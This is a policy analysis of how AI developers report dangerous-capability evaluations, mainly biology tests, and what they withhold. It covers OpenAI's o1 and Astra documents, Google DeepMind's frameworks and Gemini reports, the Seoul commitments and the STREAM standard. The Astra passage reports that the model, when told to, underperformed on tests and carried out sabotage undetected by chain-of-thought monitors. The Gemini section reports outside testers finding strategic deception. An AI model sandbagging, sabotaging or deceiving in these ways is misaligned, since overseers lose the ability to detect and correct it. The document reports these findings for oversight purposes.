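On ProtocolQA, the model did about as well as experts who could use Google. Righetti thought the test was fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been reassuring. OpenAI compared the model only with GPT-4o and left out the expert score. The test's authors had already published that score, so security was not a reason to omit it.

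The tacit-knowledge test comes closer to measuring the danger. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific and did not release the questions. In September, OpenAI also gave no expert score for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the model's 69% was good or bad. Righetti pointed out that experts often disagree about the right answers in difficult multiple-choice tests, and that 69% might already match human performance.

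The model was clearly worse than experts only on Cloning Scenarios. But its makers designed that test to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and Righetti doubted that a would-be attacker needs to solve problems that hard. The experts could also use specialised DNA software and break each problem into steps, while the model had to answer in one go. A pilot study by the American AI safety institute found that giving models such software had no clear effect on their scores on this test, though a better set-up might still help.

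Righetti also wondered whether OpenAI had made a measurement error, because four of the five models it tested scored exactly 39.4%. The small number of questions may explain the tie. He gave the number as 41, but OpenAI used 33, so 39.4% is 13 correct answers, and each correct answer adds about three points to the score. With so few questions, a model that scored 39.4% could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 56%, so even the one clear gap is uncertain.

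A model's score when working alone may also understate how much it helps a person. Righetti pieced together results from several OpenAI documents for an earlier set of long questions. Novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o by itself may have scored close to zero. He could not be sure of the comparison because OpenAI did not say whether it had changed the questions or the marking between documents, although one sentence would have been enough to do so.

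Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he was not sure that OpenAI could either. He also gave OpenAI credit for publishing much more about its tests than other companies did, and said he could criticise the tests only because of that.

### What the December figures added

Three months later, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) included the expert scores that had been missing for the tacit-knowledge test. The median expert got 57%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert, but none beat the consensus. Without these scores, readers in September could not tell that a model described as unable to replace laboratory skills had outscored the median expert on a multiple-choice test of the field's unwritten details.

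Publishing the two percentages in December does not appear to have helped anyone build a weapon, and publishing them in September would have been no more dangerous. OpenAI may not have had them by then because it was still collecting expert scores for some of its tests. If so, it should have told readers that it was making the judgment without a human comparison.

Even with the expert scores, a reader cannot tell why 69% led to a rating of "medium" without knowing the threshold. On this test, o1-preview had passed the threshold if that meant outperforming a typical expert, but was still eleven points short if it meant outperforming the consensus of a group of experts. Outperforming a typical expert seems at least as relevant a threshold, because a novice advised by such an expert would already be much better off.

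In the September card, OpenAI said that its team used "indicators" to connect test results with risk levels, and that the Safety Advisory Group investigated further when a model reached or approached one. OpenAI published no values for the biology indicators. Publishing them would have been no more hazardous than publishing the biology thresholds that Anthropic had printed six months earlier, but OpenAI would have had to explain itself if it released a model that exceeded one of them.

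Leaving out a breakdown of scores by pathogen is much easier to defend than some other omissions, because publishing one would be a clear attention hazard. An outside reviewer ought to see the breakdown, though, since the average alone could mislead. Righetti noted that an average of about 69% could conceal a very high score on questions about one pathogen and a low score on another, which matters a great deal for the risk.

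For the December card, OpenAI also rewrote ProtocolQA's 108 multiple-choice questions to require short written answers and had 19 scientists with doctorates take the new version. The median expert scored 42% and the consensus score was 57%. All the models scored below both. The new format is more realistic, because nobody in a laboratory gets a list of possible faults to choose from. It is also harder, so by Righetti's reasoning a failure on it is less reassuring than a failure on the original. Readers who saw only that the models scored below experts in December would not know that o1-preview had matched experts on the easier version.

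A report that gives expert scores should also describe the experts. On BioLP-bench, a published test of the same kind, o1-preview scored 36% and the average expert 38.4%. The test's creator, commenting on Righetti's post, was troubled that models' scores on it did not track their scores on ProtocolQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA but 7% on BioLP-bench, and GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. Another participant replied that human experts also did about half as well on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, so BioLP-bench might be harder. The creator was not sure that the two groups of experts were comparable, since his were graduate students and ProtocolQA's had doctorates.

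For other tests, the December card gives only the evaluators' judgments. Specialists from Signature Science, a firm with national-security expertise, tried to use a version of o1 without safety training to design new chemical and biological weapons. They rated 22 of their 34 attempts medium risk and 12 low. OpenAI was right not to publish the attempts, because a scenario for a new weapon is dangerous even if the model's help was poor. Readers have to trust the raters, but they know the number of attempts and the distribution of ratings.

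OpenAI used no classified American information when it evaluated nuclear weapons risk, and it acknowledged that this prevented it from assessing some steps in making a weapon. The company lacked part of the evidence, so more disclosure would not have helped. The acknowledgment was useful because readers could otherwise have taken the low rating as the result of a complete test.

### Version 2 gives grounds for cutting

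Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) adds a clause on public disclosure. For "major deployments", OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area it tracks, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive information. It will also describe the safeguards for models beyond the high threshold. It may redact or summarise this material "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

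This is an improvement because a reader can now compare a system card with a list and see whether something is missing. But the words "such as" allow cuts on other grounds, and the clause does not require OpenAI to mark a cut or state which ground applies. It also does not specify who decides what is necessary.

The permission to summarise may matter more than the permission to redact. Neither intellectual property nor safety would justify redacting an expert's median score, but OpenAI can omit it from a summary without claiming that it is dangerous.

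OpenAI now sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores it decides in advance will suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. These thresholds are not on the list of things it will publish. The Safety Advisory Group also makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, so a score above the threshold does not decide the outcome by itself. That flexibility is reasonable because these tests agree poorly with one another, but outsiders who do not know the threshold cannot tell when the group has overridden it.

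Version 2 defines high risk in biology more precisely. A model is high risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline the same as attackers gain access to newer models. The definition still gives no measure of "meaningful".

Version 2's section on outside participation no longer includes the promise of audits. OpenAI instead commits to working with third parties to test a model's abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". An outside group could do excellent work under these terms, but OpenAI can also comply with them without letting anyone check any scores.

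In its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which seems broader than "major deployments". It also renamed the scorecard the Capabilities Report. Under version 2, that report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, and the public receives "information about" the results.

OpenAI's strongest disclosure promise applies when it lowers its own safety requirements, which it may do if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

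### The Astra documents

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the model's safety in seven points, with no biology results and no mention of redactions. It refers readers to the full system card, so the omission of biology is not by itself evidence of secrecy. But in version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises evaluations for every area it tracks, and someone who read only the overview would not learn Astra's risk level in biology or the scores behind it.

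The overview also gives few figures for cyberattacks. It restates OpenAI's judgment that Astra had reached the critical level, but omits the tests, scores and rule behind it. These details matter less when a developer says a model has crossed a threshold than when it says a model has not, because overstating the danger would usually be against its commercial interest. They still matter for judging the next model and whether the safeguards are in proportion to the threat.

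OpenAI says its safeguards include stricter isolation of the model, encryption of saved versions and monitoring of all the model's activity. It also trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The overview does not explain what gets a user flagged, presumably because people who knew could avoid it. OpenAI also says that Astra resists attempts to break through the safeguards significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not give the overall success rate of such attempts against either model, and the risk of evasion does not explain that omission.

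Version 2 called for OpenAI to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". The overview lists protections but not the standard, so a reader cannot check from the overview alone whether the protections meet it.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about a weakness. Developers can monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI could have withheld this finding on the ground that it exposes a defence, but published it without the details of how the model evaded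 monitoring. That choice is roughly consistent with the stated reasons for secrecy.

In the full system card's dated change log, OpenAI (2026) records that on 22 September it added a note about updates to some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can therefore see that the tests changed after release. A similar log of redactions, with the subject and reason for each, would let them see where OpenAI had used its permission to withhold information.

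## Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul exception

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. In it, the company did not promise to publish any test results. Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where openness would add to the risk or give away too much commercial information. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework three times without adding that promise. It has still published a good deal about its Gemini models, and the Seoul text is a better standard than the framework for judging those reports.

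### A framework with no disclosure section

The company had been fairly open about its tests before it had a policy. In March 2024 its researchers published a paper on dangerous-capability evaluations of Gemini 1.0, released the previous December. They tested Gemini's ability to persuade and deceive, carry out cyberattacks, spread copies of itself, and reason about itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the paper also covers ways to assess how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. It includes forecasts of what future models will be able to do.

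The paper had no results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because those tests were still in development. Two months later, version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included biology among its four areas of risk. It left out the other three CBRN categories, but noted that the company was already testing for them separately. By then, unfinished tests could no longer fully explain the lack of detail. The framework does not describe the separate tests or give a reason for the omission.

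Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". A model would reach the first biology threshold if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, compared with other means. The framework does not indicate how much help is significant.

Google DeepMind's plan for testing was more precise. It aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. It would set the pass mark for its tests low enough that a model would reach it at least one such interval before reaching the real threshold. This is sensible because a model that scores below the pass mark should be safe to leave until the next round. But an outsider would need the pass mark and each model's effective compute to check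 this, and the framework does not promise to publish either.

The framework's only plan for informing outsiders about test results is in its list of future work. Google DeepMind was "exploring internal policies" for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached an evaluation threshold. It also promised to publish substantive revisions of the framework "as appropriate", but these would show changes to the policy, not how any model had performed in the tests.

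### What the Seoul clause allows companies to withhold

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's announcement of the Seoul agreement, lists public transparency among the commitments and mentions no exceptions. The full text appears in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policies. It commits companies to being open with the public about how they assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards, except insofar as this "would increase risk" or would reveal commercially sensitive material "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

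The commercial exception requires a company to weigh its own loss against the public's gain, so a rival's interest in the information is not enough to justify withholding it. For example, a company should publish the number of attempts a model had at each task, because readers need it to understand the score and a rival might learn only a little from it. The full method for training a model to stop refusing dangerous questions might help a rival much more and tell most readers much less.

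It is less clear whether the company must do the same weighing when it claims that publication would increase risk, because the phrase about societal benefit could apply to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, any increase in risk, however small, is enough to justify withholding details. A company could then withhold almost anything about a biology test, because even public material can create an attention hazard. It makes more sense to weigh the benefits of publication in both cases, since secrecy has its own risks if it hides a badly designed test. The drafters may still have wanted safety to override everything else.

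Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* interpreted the clause to mean that companies need not provide "any information" when an exception applies. But the words "except insofar as" are narrower. They let a company withhold only the part that would do harm, and it must still publish the rest. For example, a company that withholds a marking guide because it is dangerous must still publish the score.

Most of the reasons developers give for secrecy fit one of the two exceptions. Disclosing details that help attackers or expose a safeguard would increase risk. Disclosing details that spoil a test arguably would too, because the developer might then fail to notice that a later model is dangerous. Trade secrets fall under the commercial exception, but neither exception covers withholding details to avoid embarrassment.

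The clause does not name anyone to apply these tests, so each company applies both to its own information. This is a particular problem for the commercial exception, because the company has to weigh its own interests against everyone else's. The company does not have to mark what it left out or state which exception it relied on. The commitments are also voluntary, and a reader who suspects that a company has withheld too much has nowhere to appeal.

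A company with good reason not to publish information "should still" share it with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints, "as appropriate". The text defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. It lists the signatory as Google, which is American, but the British announcement lists "Google / Google DeepMind", and Google DeepMind is based in London. Google can share information with both governments anyway. As with Anthropic's confidential list, though, neither government has to tell the public whether the company withheld too much.

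Under the next paragraph, which has no exceptions, companies should explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models' risks and check whether the companies follow their frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so.

### Telling governments, sometimes

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, was the first with a disclosure section. It concerns governments and does not mention the public. The company "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if three conditions hold:

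- It judges that a model has reached a critical threshold.
- It judges that the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".
- Sharing the information would help the development of safe AI.

The information "may include" the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and the plan for safeguards, all subject to confidentiality, security and proprietary concerns. The company may also consider telling other organisations.

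The word "unmitigated" greatly narrows the disclosure section. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, the framework allows general availability only after an internal body has judged the model's safeguards adequate. Google DeepMind can then regard the risk as mitigated, so the section no longer applies. The section also does not cover a model that falls just short of a threshold. A government's second opinion would be especially useful in these cases, because the company may have overestimated its safeguards or underestimated the model.

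The Seoul commitments have no such conditions. They ask companies to share with trusted actors the details they cannot publish, whether or not a model has reached a threshold.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) made only small changes to the wording of the disclosure section, and version 3.1 (17 April 2026) changed only the section's spelling.

The changes to the thresholds matter more to outsiders. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the cyberattack thresholds if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". It reached one of the AI research thresholds if it substantially sped up progress, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 dropped both figures, though neither could have helped an attacker. Under the new wording, a model reached the cyberattack threshold if it provided enough uplift to cause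 "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the AI research threshold if it substantially accelerated progress from "historical rates".

The biology threshold changed in a similar way. In version 2.0, a model reached it by significantly helping someone with few resources cause mass casualties. Since version 3.0, a model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources uplift "in reference scenarios" that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. The framework does not describe these scenarios. There is a strong reason to withhold them if they set out how an attack would work, but the public threshold now depends on a private threat model. The company could still say how many deaths or how much damage it counts as severe.

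Google DeepMind also became less specific about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, an early warning that it may be nearing a critical threshold. Version 3.0 refers instead to "the appropriate governance function", and the new governance section in version 3.1 does not name any council. The framework gives no reason for omitting the names, and security does not seem to require it.

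A member of the research institute GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered version 3.1 an improvement overall. The new version added a lower tier of thresholds for "significant" harm, so the company has to respond before a risk becomes "severe". But the reviewer noted that the framework does not explain how the two differ in practice and still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. The reviewer suggested that Google DeepMind publish risk reports, as Anthropic had committed to do.

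Version 3.1 also lets the company respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical threshold. This can be reasonable, since an alert that comes too early is not very useful. But the framework does not give values for the alert thresholds, so outsiders would not know that one had changed unless the company told them. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should publicly explain changes in their approach and the reasons for them.

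### Gemini 2.5 Pro and a late report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this broke promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives some safety information and explains the company's publication schedule. Google would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, and the next would come once the 2.5 series left preview and became generally available. Neither Seoul exception covers this delay. People were already using the preview, and a product schedule does not make test results dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive. But the Seoul clause sets no deadline, so it is hard to prove that Google broke it.

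The delay looks worse given what the company disclosed about the model's abilities. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, although further analysis found it was below the critical threshold. The report does not specify whether the version launched in March had reached the alert threshold.

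### What the Gemini 3 Pro report leaves out

Google DeepMind published the Gemini 3 Pro report in November 2025, the month it released the model, and concluded that the model had not reached any critical threshold. Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations, but this one gives far more detail in some areas than in others.

| Area | What the report gives | What is missing |
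|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Scores on three outside question sets; other results in words | The company's own questions and attack scenarios, how many there were, and the alert threshold |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard tasks solved and none of 13 newer ones; the tools and number of attempts | The alert threshold, and partial progress on the newer tasks |
| Harmful manipulation | The design and results of a study with 610 people | The alert threshold |
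| AI research | Scores on a published test, with time limits and attempts | The alert threshold |
| Evading human control | 3 of 11 situational-awareness tasks and 1 of 4 stealth tasks solved; the tests are public | Why the report elsewhere counts five stealth tasks |

The missing alert threshold matters most for CBRN weapons. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical threshold. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under a revised method that Google DeepMind describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

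Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a test of multi-step DNA work, and showed no statistically significant change on a test of fixing problems in virology experiments. The difference in the alert may therefore come from the new method rather than from the newer model being less dangerous. The old threshold may well have been too cautious, and it is better to estimate real harm than to rely on written tests alone. But the report gives neither threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared under the old rule. If the thresholds were simple scores, publishing them would reveal little to an attacker. If they depended on particular attack scenarios, the company could at least have reported whether the new model would have set off the old alert.

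Most of the other CBRN results are qualitative. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help found that the model mainly saved time, and that its answers lacked the detail or the correct steps an attacker would need. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable, but added little to what was already on the web. The risk exception clearly covers the experts' questions and the model's answers, but not the number of experts or scenarios. The report does give participant numbers for its manipulation study.

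Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work related to a biological threat. Some had help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. This is better evidence of practical uplift than a written test, and the company counted it towards its conclusion. But the report does not give the number of participants or either group's results. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, so Google DeepMind may not have been free to publish the unfinished results. If so, the company could have explained this in a sentence.

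The cyberattack section is much easier to check. Google DeepMind counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 75 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 1% chance of success on each would solve a task about 53% of the time, compared with about 10% if it had ten attempts. A failure is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model could not do the task with the tools it had. Readers can also see a discrepancy between the company's warning that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from more attempts than earlier models and the appendix, which lists 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

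Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 put it above the alert threshold, so the company relied on the 13 newer tasks to show that it was below the critical threshold. Each of these tasks simulates a whole attack with several stages, and the model completed none from start to finish. It would score zero on a task even if it failed only at the last stage, where an attacker with some skill might be able to supply the missing step. Google DeepMind's researchers had worked on measuring this kind of near miss in their March 2024 paper, but the report gives no such measure for these tasks. The company hoped to publish more details later.

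It did explain a few other omissions. It left out two AI research tasks because they required internet access, and retired some older cyberattack tests because they added little information. It gave no reason for the gaps in the CBRN results and did not invoke either Seoul exception.

Google DeepMind also did not explain why it left most of its outside testers unnamed. The report refers to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell how many there were. One or more of them rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four levels that have no public definition. Some testers may have wanted anonymity for security or contractual reasons, but it prevents readers from judging their expertise or asking them whether the report summarizes their work fairly. The company did publish some unwelcome findings. It reported that outside testers had found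 a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and added its own judgment that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection.

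## Biology tests: proposals for what can safely be published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decided for itself which details of its biology tests to withhold, and rarely explained particular omissions. In 2025, two groups proposed rules for making that decision item by item. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* on 18 March. In August, researchers outside the companies published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

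### The industry's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers.

- **Public.** The research question, the area of biology, the type of test and an outline of its content, the models tested, the participants' background, sample tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. If the test itself is already public, the developer should report its methods and results in full.
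- **Trusted experts.** Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and "model enhancements", which is the Forum's term for elicitation. These experts may work for governments, other developers, suppliers or research groups.
- **Private.** Weaknesses that someone could exploit in a particular model, the data that made the model better at a biology test, and private test questions. Only the people who need these to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national-security agency, should have them.

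The proposed default is to share information with a wider audience only when there is "high confidence" that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. This caution makes sense because nobody can take back a published document. But the default is based only on the danger of publishing, so an item the developer is unsure about stays private however much readers need it.

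For eight of the 18 kinds, the right tier can depend on the results. A developer should normally name the model it tested, for example, but not if the results reveal a weakness in it that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. It can disclose such a weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more of everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is a good argument, because a model that failed the tests has produced little that would help an attacker, and readers have more need to check a reassuring claim than an alarming one. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish little more than the overall risk level.

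The tiers do not bind developers. The Forum drew them from discussions with experts and described them as "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms", a description that Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) repeated in December. The developers were in effect advising themselves on what to disclose. Because they had an interest in keeping the public list short, an item's inclusion is good evidence that publishing it is safe, but its omission is much weaker evidence of danger. For instance, many of the experts wanted elicitation to be public, but the Forum left it off the list because too few agreed. It suggested that developers could still publish general principles, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours they spent.

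The tiers do not require a developer to disclose that it has withheld something, or the trusted experts to tell the public anything.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has eight authors. Tegan McCaslin is an independent researcher, Jide Alaga and Chris Painter work at METR, and Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe work at SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models. Tom Reed and Luca Righetti are at GovAI, and Rishi Bommasani is at Stanford. The standard began as a checklist by Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview the year before. The three lead authors each expanded the checklist separately, then merged their versions. They took comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final draft to grade two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording that had caused trouble.

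The result is 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and marking, the elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. For each criterion, a report scores one point for meeting the fuller requirement, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so usually only 19 to 23 apply to any one test.

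STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a useless test. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert score that appears only in the test-makers' paper.

Under the proposal, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. That is too strict to be a useful pass mark, because the criteria are not equally important. A report gets as much credit for describing how its human graders were recruited as for stating the score that would have indicated danger. The specific criteria a report misses are a better guide than its total.

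STREAM gives developers two ways to handle hazardous details. A developer can black out parts of a sample question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. It can also give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report, in which case it loses no points for the omission. STREAM lists examples of details that might need this treatment, including critical steps in an attack and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Developers may treat other details the same way if they reasonably believe that publishing them would be against the public interest.

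The independent body's public statement is the main advantage over the Forum's middle tier, in which experts learn the details but tell the public nothing. The statement's value depends on what the body saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes a range of access to a developer's internal results, from yes-or-no answers to full transcripts. A body that received only yes-or-no answers would mostly be repeating the developer's claims.

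### One test under both proposals

In the invented test described earlier, a model solves 58% of 200 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, while practising virologists, say 20 of them, solve 50%. The table shows what the developer would do with the test's main details under each proposal.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: laboratory virology | Public, though the developer may say only "biology" if the results are worrying | Public |
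| Sample size: 200 questions, 20 virologists | Neither number is on the list; limitations such as low statistical power are public | Public, with how the developer recruited the virologists |
| Human baseline: 50% | Public | Public, with the margin of error, the time allowed and the resources available |
| Model's score: 58% | Public, unless it reveals an exploitable weakness | Public, with the margin of error and the number of runs |
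| Threshold: beating the virologists | Not on the list; the overall risk level is public, and detailed interpretation is for trusted experts | Public, with the reason for it and whether it came before the test |
| Elicitation: ten attempts, a search tool, training against refusals | For trusted experts, though an outline may be public | Public, except for sensitive details that an independent body has seen |
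| Questions and marking guide | One redacted question is public; the rest are private | One redacted question and answer are public; the rest may stay private |
| Threat model: a small group that would get stuck in the laboratory | The full version is for trusted experts | An outline is public: the attacker, the kind of weapon and the ability that would help |

Neither proposal would have the developer publish the most dangerous material, namely the 200 questions and the exact step where the group would get stuck. The proposals are also closer on threat models than the table may suggest, because the Forum restricts only "fully specified" ones. STREAM's model answer describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, for whom laboratory technique is a major barrier. This description is probably general enough for the Forum's public tier.

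The most important difference is whether the developer must disclose its thresholds. A developer could follow the Forum's tiers and publish the 58%, the 50% and a rating of "medium risk" without revealing what score would have meant high risk. Readers of OpenAI's o1 results were in much the same position. Under STREAM, the developer must state which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and what combination of results would have led to a higher rating. It gets full credit only if it also says whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. The Forum doesn't argue that publishing thresholds is dangerous, and Anthropic had published some of its own a year earlier.

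Sample size also affects whether the result shows that the model outperforms the virologists, who scored 50%. With 200 questions, the model's true success rate is plausibly between 51% and 65%, so even the low end is just above their score. With 50 questions, the range would be about 44% to 71%, which includes 50%.

The Forum's outline of elicitation might mention a search tool and 300 hours of work but leave out the ten attempts, which STREAM requires developers to report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also favours fuller reporting, including transparent documentation of metrics, datasets and protocols, but its advice is for AI evaluations in general rather than for dangerous biology.

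### What developers published in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

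No report came close to meeting all the criteria on any test. The Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria on its best-described test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. But the reports had different strengths. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues considered, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so any of the companies could have improved its report considerably by copying the others.

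The scores are not a fair measure of compliance with STREAM, because all three graders had helped write the standard and it did not exist when the companies wrote their reports. The Forum's tiers are a fairer test, because they came out four weeks before the earliest of the three reports and all three companies were involved in the Forum.

By that test, two of the omissions are hard to excuse. None of the reports included a sample question, although the Forum recommends including one with hazardous details blacked out. This mattered most for the Claude report's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to reason and plan. OpenAI had shown how to redact an example the year before, in its GPT-4 trial. Publishing a single question also carries much less risk of contamination than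 publishing the whole set.

The Gemini report omitted expert scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but they could learn little from this about how dangerous it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the new model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of the comparisons is imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the comparison with experts would give a reader a very different impression of the risk than the comparison with earlier models. The expert scores had already been published, and the Forum thinks that stating human performance is unlikely to increase risk.

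The danger of publishing certain details might explain some of the other gaps. No report fully described its elicitation methods, and the Forum reserves those details for trusted experts. The reports also did not specify what evidence would have changed their conclusions, but the Forum does not ask for that.

Seemingly dull details, such as a test's answer format, can also matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this was not concealment. But a reader who did not know the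 format could not have suspected that the tie came from using an easier version.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared a wider range of companies in July 2025. It rated the biological and chemical results for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed and those for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. Anthropic's report gave 36 pages to tests for severe risks, OpenAI's 16, Google DeepMind's eight and Meta's one. The institute found no biology results for the xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI models it examined. In its next edition, published in December, it noted that xAI had since published scores for Grok 4 on four biological and chemical tests, but it still found no mention of such tests from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

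These indicators are useful for spotting missing reports, but less reliable on details. According to them, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report includes human comparisons in this area, but Reed and colleagues found none. Reed and colleagues checked each test against a written rubric, so their finding deserves more weight.

Meta's report on Llama 4 is the clearest case of an omission that the risk of helping attackers cannot explain. Meta disclosed that experts had designed tests of whether the model could help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta did not give the tests' scope, method or risk classification, and the July comparison found no quantitative results. Meta belongs to the Forum, whose public tier includes the type of test, the main findings and the study's limitations. Readers had unusually good reason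 to want these details because Meta let anyone download Llama 4's weights, so it could not withdraw the model if its tests turned out to be inadequate.

Thresholds may also be missing because some developers have not settled on any. In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms.

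Copying other companies' best practices would help less with setting thresholds than with governance. A framework that combined the best features of every company's framework would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. These scores measure written commitments rather than test reports, and a company may do more than it has promised. But a developer with no definite threshold could say so without helping an attacker, and readers would learn that its risk rating was a matter of judgment.

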